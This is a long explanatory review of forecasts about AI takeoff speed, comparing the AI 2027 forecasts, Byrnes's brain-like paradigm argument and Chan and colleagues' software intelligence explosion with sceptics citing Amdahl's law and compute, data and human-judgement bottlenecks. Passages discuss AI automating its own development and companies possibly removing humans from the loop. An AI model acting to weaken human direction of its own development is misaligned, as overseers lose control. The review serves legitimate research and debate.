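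Christiano expressed his scenario, often called a "slow takeoff", as a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling in one year requires 100%. In 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote, world output took about 15 years to double. Despite the "slow" label, Christiano expects the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last only years. He and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about how much changes beforehand.

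Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible many years earlier, but he lists wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. They show that clever people can miss a useful idea even when investment is large. However, none of them involved anything as broad as intelligence, and far more people are now looking for improvements in AI than ever looked for them in luggage.

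### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes wrote *Foom & Doom 1* against the common assumption that today's language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. His argument has five premises:

1. There is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The brain's design fits in a small genome, and without further modification it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers.
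2. Language models lack this core and will not reach superintelligence by other means first.
3. An AI with this core would need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train and run one at human level.
4. Once the new approach did anything impressive, getting to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for a rapid takeoff based on language models, has millions of person-years of research in the same interval.
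5. The world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

Everything here except the existing stock of chips depends on a new paradigm, and that stock is far more than needed only if the third premise is right. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and Byrnes expects his system to need a thousandth as many. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations, perhaps the number a human brain performs in a lifetime, would cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, training Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford. However, he does not defend the compute estimate in the essay, which weakens the argument because so much of it depends on that estimate.

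He does explain why so little research would remain. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also prevent it from doing impressive work at all. Once it passed that point, developers could make it larger and faster or run many copies.

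Byrnes estimates that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run of a couple of weeks could complete the step. The system might then improve itself, but this would only shorten the end of an already short process. When he wrote the essay, he thought the discovery itself was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes replies to Christiano's argument that gradual progress requires a bottleneck, something that keeps an impressive system from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot see what it would be. He adds that if developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become much more useful once people understood the main idea.

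A reply to the essay suggests that the algorithm's efficiency would be a bottleneck. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain, and closing that gap would take time. Developers would run this inefficient version in large data centres and combine it with language models, so it would be useful more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A large stock of chips therefore supports both sides of the argument, because it allows a finished system to expand immediately but also makes unfinished systems useful sooner.

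The game-playing evidence is mixed too. In one training run, according to the reply, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to beyond the best between hours 15 and 40. But the commenter warns that comparisons within one run can make progress look faster than it is, and estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. In both chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the human range.

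Reinforcement learning is a useful precedent because it was a new paradigm, and about two decades passed between Tesauro's backgammon program and the major practical advances. This suggests that a method can produce an impressive result long before it works well across many domains. Byrnes could reasonably answer that researchers in the 1990s had far less compute, and that he is predicting a more general algorithm. Still, 30 person-years seems very low for a method that would have to work in every field.

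### How the arguments look in 2026

Recent progress has mostly followed Christiano's pattern. Several companies already sell weaker systems that people find useful, and no one has built a superintelligence yet. Progress has also been very fast. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Christiano's economic prediction is still undecided. Even if AI improves gradually, the prediction could fail if superintelligence arrives before businesses have had four years to put weaker systems to work.

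The same progress makes the range between stalling and taking off look wider than Yudkowsky suggested. AI systems have for some time contributed substantially to building their successors while still relying on people for direction, which puts them within that range. He did allow for such systems, and he expected them to keep moving towards an explosion. Nobody knows whether the range ends in a sharp threshold.

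Language models are weaker evidence about Byrnes's forecast, because he expects the explosion to come from something else. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded around February 2026, he says that if he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would have been surprised by what language models can now do. He also withdraws his earlier claim that they would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some ways while remaining permanently worse than people in others.

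Byrnes's main reason for expecting a new paradigm is continual learning. People keep changing their long-term knowledge as they work, while a language model mostly keeps new ideas in its context window, the limited text it can consider at once. He imagines sealing millions of people away for thousands of years with no outside information. Humanity essentially went through this, and invented language, science and a global economy. He doubts that a similar population of language models could keep building new concepts on the ones they had already invented.

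In a comment published with the interview, a reader suggests getting around the problem by having a million copies of one model each gather a week of experience, which developers could use to train the next model a month later. Byrnes thinks the models would also train on their own mistakes and become less reliable over time. Another commenter replies that experiments and human review could filter out many of the mistakes. Filtering should work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. How well it would work elsewhere is much less clear.

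In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools comparable to a search engine, and in the interview he still says they do worse the further they go beyond existing human knowledge. He argues that they can solve new Olympiad mathematics problems because they were trained on tens of thousands of published ones that rely on a limited set of techniques. His interviewer objects that every proof is built from the same few rules of reasoning, so needing similarity to past work may limit the models very little.

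Even if Byrnes is right that something is missing, adding it may not require starting from scratch. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, treats AI methods as a family tree, with multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010 and the Transformer in 2017. He asks how far back a future general AI would branch off, and thinks it will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If the missing piece can be added to a Transformer, the companies that already train Transformers could adopt it quickly and improve it in stages. A small group would have a better chance of surprising everyone if the new method branched off much earlier and made those companies' experience less useful.

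Even gradual progress might leave little time to prepare. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. He describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year, without any single discovery that changes everything.

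## The case for years of progress compressed into months

AI companies might set off an intelligence explosion without first discovering a new algorithm, by using successors to today's models to automate their own research on chips they already own.

Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Barto, Pachocki and Clark. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could lead to an intelligence explosion through software alone, but they call the evidence mixed and sometimes indirect. They also think the productivity gains from automation are still below the level that would start an explosion, though probably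 approaching it.

Two of the 22 authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already set out much of the argument in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, is not one of the 22, but he holds a similar view and has given dates and probabilities for it.

### How the software loop works

Eth and Davidson describe the starting point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* as AI that can automate AI research and development. Sceptics had often asked whether such systems could design better chips fast enough to matter. Eth and Davidson reply that the systems could make large gains on existing chips, by improving network architectures, training methods and data. The loop would run like this:

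1. An AI system reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems.
2. Its developer runs as many copies as the available chips allow.
3. The copies find ways to train or run AI models with less compute.
4. The developer uses the savings to run more copies or to train a more capable successor, and the next round begins with a stronger workforce.

Chan and colleagues assume that halving the compute needed to run a model would double the research workforce, and that halving the compute needed to train one would do the same, but they call the assumption about training "potentially questionable". Running a model with less compute allows more copies, which are easy to count as extra researchers. More efficient training instead allows a better model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a slightly better one is worth. The number could be very high, since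 even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips run better software for designing chips, for example, but human engineers still do much of the work at their usual pace. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of research tasks, so each software advance would speed up more of the process than the last. They estimate that once AI does all of these tasks, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

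They also ask what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters, but it doesn't show that multiplying labour by ten would speed up progress as much as dividing it by ten would slow it down.

### Counting the automated researchers

To estimate the size of the first workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the text a company's models can produce in a day by the text needed for one day of a researcher's work. They measure both in tokens, the short fragments of text that language models process:

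researchers = 10¹³ tokens per day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷

Dividing a rough estimate of the tokens OpenAI alone could generate in a day by the tokens one AI researcher would produce in a day gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate per researcher comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million researchers. Leading AI companies employ thousands.

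The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as current ones. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers. The weakest part is the denominator, the amount of text models wrote in up to eight hours, because an AI might need to write far more than that to match a day's work by an expert.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a leading company in 2027 that spends 5% of its compute on running automated researchers. It can run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second each, or roughly 7 × 10¹² tokens a day, close to the figure for OpenAI. But they equate this workforce with 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans, or 1.5 million researchers rather than 20 million. That implies about 4.6 million tokens per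 researcher-day, near the pessimistic end of Chan and colleagues' range. Even so, the company would have hundreds of times as many researchers as it does now.

### Why copies are worth less than independent researchers

A million copies of one model would achieve much less than a million researchers with different training and ideas. The copies would share blind spots, and a copy that got stuck could get a different perspective only from a human. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of diversity would slow research to between 25% and 95% of the speed it would otherwise have, though they call this a wild guess.

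Adding more copies also helps less than making each one faster. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and all the copies would share one stock of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would go about three times as fast with 30 times as many workers, and about seven times as fast if everyone worked 30 times as fast. The extra workers could help by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and pursuing theoretical work that needs little compute.

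So the workforce estimate supports the claim that research labour would become abundant. It says little about how fast AI would then improve.

### From a larger workforce to faster progress

Chan and colleagues give an illustration of the speed. They start from an estimate that software advances currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. From past progress in three areas of AI research, they calculate that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings would then take

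4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the compression comes in the later doublings. At a constant pace, the nine doublings would take about 40 months. Here, that much software progress happens in almost a year and a half, and the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If the process ran into a bottleneck after the first few doublings, progress would have sped up noticeably, but not enough to compress years into months.

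Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how far the process could go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran many simulations, varying the initial speed-up from full automation, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how much software can improve before it reaches its effective limits. They put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance for more than ten years of progress at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from more compute as well as from software.

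The limits are very uncertain. The researchers estimated them by interviewing people about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asking others to review the answers. One author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that a critic could fairly argue for a much wider range. A wider range would make the most dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

### The AI 2027 forecast

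Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. For each interval, they estimate how long people would take without AI help, then shorten that time using a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 5, a week of research with AI improves software as much as five weeks without it. The table gives their median estimates.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Forecast time to the next milestone |
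|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer | 4 years, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best person | 95 years | 250 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best person | – | 2,000 | – |

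The first three milestones also require the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. To count as "far beyond," the superintelligent researcher must be twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

This definition leads to the 19-year figure. Suppose people needed 10 years of research to create an AI as good as the median researcher, and another 5 to match the best. Total effort grew by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years of work.

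The median estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year. People working alone would need well over a century to make the same progress if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stayed fixed. AI companies have recently been expanding both, so this is less than a century of progress at the current rate. Each year in Davidson and Houlden's figures of three or ten years represents much more progress than a year in this estimate of over a century.

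Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast, and explain why this gives a multiplier of only 5. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Most of the gain therefore comes from running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and concentrating chips on the most promising project.

The forecasters based the multiplier of 25 for a superhuman researcher on the previous section's speed-ups of 7 and 3, from faster and more numerous workers, and a factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best. They then reduced the combined figure for lack of diversity. The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The forecasters asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the value of better researchers, and took some of the evidence on compute from a poll of six AI safety researchers.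 A second method gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. A third, based on a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The forecast also allows for the possibility that a new learning method is needed. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires solving a scientific problem, such as current methods learning too slowly from limited data. They guess that people would need 2 to 15 years to solve it, and that AI coders would shorten that time.

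### How the forecast changed

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the earlier forecast with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model starts with an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It also gives more weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding eventually stops helping much because experiments run short of compute, but better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

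After full automation, the result depends on whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The new estimate is slower mostly because the group inferred a lower rate of improvement in taste from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various measures.

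The range of outcomes remains wide. In 38% of simulations the doublings still get faster from taste alone, and growing compute, which the model also includes, can lead to superintelligence even when the process is slower. After adjusting for factors outside the model, such as AI's help with making chips, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 60% in under three years. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten.

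The expected starting date, by contrast, moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two forecasters expected. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were unfolding at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

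The same revision made very fast takeoffs less likely. The older model had left out the time needed to train a new system that uses software improvements. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in that update, suspected that the model was missing other delays, so he imposed a minimum of six months on a quarter of his simulations. AI Futures Project clarified that all these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A government slowing AI development would not prove them wrong.

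### What would change their minds

Chan and colleagues name several findings that would count against an explosion. Extra research effort might produce too little improvement for progress to keep accelerating, or a few tasks might resist automation and slow everything else. Long training runs might limit the pace however capable the researchers became. The most decisive finding would be that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, in which case the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

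AI companies hold most of the evidence. To estimate the returns to research, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between human staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures in a standard form.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder is easier to check. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he estimated that AI was making software engineers at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain over their speed without AI was doubling every five months. On that trend, engineers would be 3 times as fast after five months, 5 times after ten, and 20 times after about 21 months, which is roughly where he expects coding to be fully automated. If the speed-up stayed near 2 for a year, his date would be much less likely.

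That would be much weaker evidence about the speed of what follows. When AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to emerge over the following year, and he thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than better measurements. He considered continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible missing abilities, and Byrnes has a similar view of continual learning. But Kokotajlo thought that greatly scaled-up versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research without these abilities, and that the new paradigms would follow soon after.

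Research taste is the most useful thing to measure now. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that how fast it improves is the most important unknown for a fast intelligence explosion, and that almost nobody has studied it publicly. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. Unpublished early results from P-Zero Research indicated that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers, which led him to raise his estimate slightly. Such tests could also lower his estimate if newer models kept getting better at coding but hardly improved at choosing experiments.

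## The case for faster progress without an explosion

Many people who expect AI systems to do most AI research don't expect an explosion. They think research could become several times as fast before something AI cannot speed up limits its pace. The futurist Ramez Naam takes this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The estimate depends heavily on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

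Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), cites OpenAI figures showing that the company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Counts of AI activity therefore overstate how much useful work gets done. But this doesn't mean that research became 1.6 times as fast. Agents may have helped people choose better experiments, which would make the true gain larger. The gain could also be smaller, because the company's available compute grew too (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026), which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

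### Amdahl's law

Sceptics often borrow a rule from computer design. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding and running experiments and 10 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about 5 times as fast. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can be at most ten times as fast. If AI can instantly do the work that took 99 of the 100 days, one day remains and the limit is a hundred times.

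The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the law to research in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents and that some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but that few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI models that direct other agents to run into the same problem.

The usual reply is that the share of work left to people also shrinks. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on the speedup tenfold, and going from 99% to 99.9% raises it tenfold again. Companies also have the most to gain from automating whichever task slows down the rest. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would "try to remove the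 humans, by all means".

Amdahl's law can't settle whether faster progress would become an explosion, because it takes the automated share of the work as given, and the dispute is about how quickly that share will rise. The law sets a real limit for ten years if the share stays near 90% that long, but the limit hardly matters if the share passes through 90% in a few months.

Even with a limit of ten, research that went steadily ten times as fast would compress years of progress into months. To hold the gain to a factor of three, a third of the original work would have to continue at its old pace. Sceptics therefore need to show that a large part of the work will stay slow, not just that AI can't do some task.

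### Inputs that cannot replace one another

AI research needs labour, computing power for experiments, and data, but automation directly increases only the labour. Economists call inputs complements when a large supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if labour and research compute are complements, the self-improvement loop will die out even while AI keeps adding labour. The paper also gives the counterargument that plentiful labour could get more out of each experiment.

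The strength of this argument depends on how poorly labour substitutes for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit would rule out runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips, but a year of progress would still take less than two weeks.

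Data could also run short, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises as a possible problem for forecasts of takeoff in under a year. A robot that can do any physical job might need large amounts of new recordings from the real world, which automated researchers in a data centre can't make. Real-world data matters less for work such as programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers.

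Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before founding a company to automate work. They find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two, according to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. These views are compatible if AI spreads through the whole economy. AI workers could then help to build chip factories and power stations and to collect data, so all the inputs to research would grow together.

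Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that a researcher's job consists largely of things other than reasoning, such as acting independently, working with images and other media, and staying coherent over long projects. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which together are worth far more than research. On this view, AI is unlikely to replace researchers while leaving the rest of the economy much as it was.

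But the most valuable use of AI need not come first. AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's, and can use a new system there without finding a customer. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. OpenAI says that since September 2026 it has had a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This weakens the claim that AI research will be about as hard to automate as everything else. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) forecasts that it will take about 20 years for AI to be able to do all remote work, which also looks too slow given OpenAI's claim. The argument about complementary inputs is unaffected, because it applies even if AI replaces every researcher tomorrow.

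In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to limits outside the laboratory. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. They also argue that developers can learn some things only from real use, as makers of self-driving cars had to on public roads. These are good reasons to expect slow change in hospitals or courts, but they apply less to a company that uses AI to improve its own training code, because a test of that code can give useful feedback within hours.

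### People who choose the goals

Even with plenty of compute and data, someone has to decide what to try and whether it worked. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball considers how much this matters by imagining a laboratory with 1,000 research staff. There, 800 look for efficiency gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new paradigms.

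Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research makes a laboratory's use of compute about 4 times as efficient each year. He then considers several ways automated researchers might change that rate. The first two columns below give his cases, and the other two follow from them.

| Effect of automated researchers | Efficiency gain per year | Doublings per year | Pace compared with people alone |
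|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Annual gain is 20% larger | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Annual gain is twice as large | 8-fold | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Annual gain is ten times as large | 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball calls the last case extreme and thinks it unlikely. Yet it is less than three times today's pace when measured in doublings, the unit that models of an explosion use. Ten times today's pace would be 20 doublings a year, or about a million-fold gain, so "ten times more progress" can mean very different things. The case also assumes only ten times as many researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that a company could run the equivalent of thousands of times its present research staff.

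The 200 people working on new paradigms are harder to model. Ball wrote in early 2026 that AI models often failed completely at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas. He suggested they might not need to, since one brilliant person could use many automated junior researchers to test ideas that would otherwise have waited years. How much that helps depends on how many good ideas people have, which nobody knows.

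If compute stays scarce, people will also keep arguing over who gets it. Ball expects this kind of internal politics to be much harder to automate than coding. Lambert doubts that any company will hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI models and let them run research from beginning to end.

OpenAI's account of its own work mostly supports this. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI reports that researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, as we would expect if the reply to Amdahl's law is right.

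How much human judgement slows research depends on how often it is needed. A manager who must approve every experiment would hold up a million agents. One who sets a direction each month and reviews the best results would hold them up much less, even though a person would still choose all the goals. The limit is also partly a choice, because a company could keep people in charge for safety or give up that control to get ahead of a competitor.

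### What the "self" is

Even if a company let AI choose the goals, it would still need to know that success on the tasks it can measure makes a system better at AI research in general. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) approaches this problem by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is.

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but argues that they won't necessarily extend to the other abilities a system would need to improve itself, such as noticing that a whole approach has failed. Each automatic check replaces human judgement on a particular task, and a model can't yet produce equally good checks for every layer of its own system.

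Self-improvement is already happening, with people as part of it, if the "self" is a whole company, including its staff, data and chips. If the "self" is only the model, it is improving against standards that mostly come from outside it. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share blind spots, so they may keep amplifying the same ideas when they need new ones.

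Naam reaches a similar conclusion about large groups of agents. He writes that they can solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the benefit of adding agents falls off very quickly and may disappear. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. Many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This seems to be a counterexample, though we don't know how far a few copies of the same model would have got.

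Lambert illustrates the gap between narrow and general progress with examples from training language models. Agents can already lower a model's prediction error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. In post-training, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that automated searches for network designs and settings excited people while he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he did his job. He expects language models to do more than those searches did, though not enough to replace top researchers soon.

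The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is more like mathematics than the sceptics allow. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he argues that both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He writes that wherever AI could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has also argued for a year and a half that weaknesses in how models learn make them less useful at work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

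Patel's comparison works best for parts of AI research where results can be measured quickly and reliably, such as making a training run cheaper. It works less well for judging whether a new model is better across thousands of uses. But a narrow skill can lead to general gains, because a company that makes training cheaper can use the savings to train a model that is better at many things. Salvaggio's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a model improving entirely by itself than against the idea of a company using narrow systems to build general ones.

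### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field and colleagues asked researchers about these questions in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Many of the researchers took recursive self-improvement seriously without being convinced that it would lead to explosive growth. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" and expected something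 much more gradual.

The clearest split was between company researchers and academics. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proven wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises. Both groups also have reasons to lean the way they do. Companies need to impress investors and tend to attract believers, while one doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

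The sample is too small and too far from random to show what AI researchers as a whole believe. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the rapid progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas, but the difficulty would be telling good ones from bad.

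Field and colleagues also asked what would change the participants' minds. Coding ability was the most common answer, followed by demonstrations of autonomous research. The more specific milestones included:

- An AI system completes tasks that take a person 40 hours. METR's latest figure for public models is 27.
- It writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.
- It trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself. A-Evolve-Training has since done something similar for the post-training of a larger model.
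- It makes AI researchers ten times as productive.
- It gets better at judging research ideas, including in areas it wasn't trained on.
- It proposes a new paradigm for post-training and verifies that it works on a model with around 30 billion parameters.

The coding milestones are the easiest to check, but reaching them won't do much to settle the disagreement, because seventeen of the participants already expected AI to master coding first and become more autonomous at research later. Getting better at judging unfamiliar ideas, or inventing a new paradigm that works at scale, would be much stronger evidence against the sceptics, who expect AI to lack these abilities.

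## Whether engineering alone is enough or new methods are needed

If AI systems stay weak at judging unfamiliar ideas, recursive self-improvement will have to come mostly from research engineering. In May 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* that this could be enough. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to in order to automate its own development.

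### Clark's case for patient engineering

Clark says the field usually advances when researchers scale up some part of a system that works well, such as the amount of data or compute, find an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and scale it up again. Occasionally, a new idea makes AI far more efficient, as he says happened with the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text. The rest is mostly unglamorous engineering. He thinks AI could even choose which settings to vary in the next experiment, where a researcher's intuition helps.

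AI has become very good at this kind of work. One of Clark's examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He concludes that even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights. He gives a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He gives only a 30% chance for 2027 because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown in a major way.

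That last judgement may already be out of date. Clark treated AI's mathematical results as a tentative sign of creativity, and in May he could cite only modest ones, such as the 13 correct solutions to Erdős problems. AI has since solved much harder problems, including Navier–Stokes.

A bigger problem is that his argument is more about whether AI can close the loop than about how fast the loop would then run. A model could close it by following a known recipe and still produce only a slightly better successor. The cycle he describes also uses more compute each time, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a roughly constant stock of chips.

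### Where present methods might plateau

The opposing argument is that today's methods work well only where a computer can check the answer, as in DeepSeek's recipe. A program can check a maths answer in seconds, but someone has to pursue a research direction, perhaps for months, before anyone can check it.

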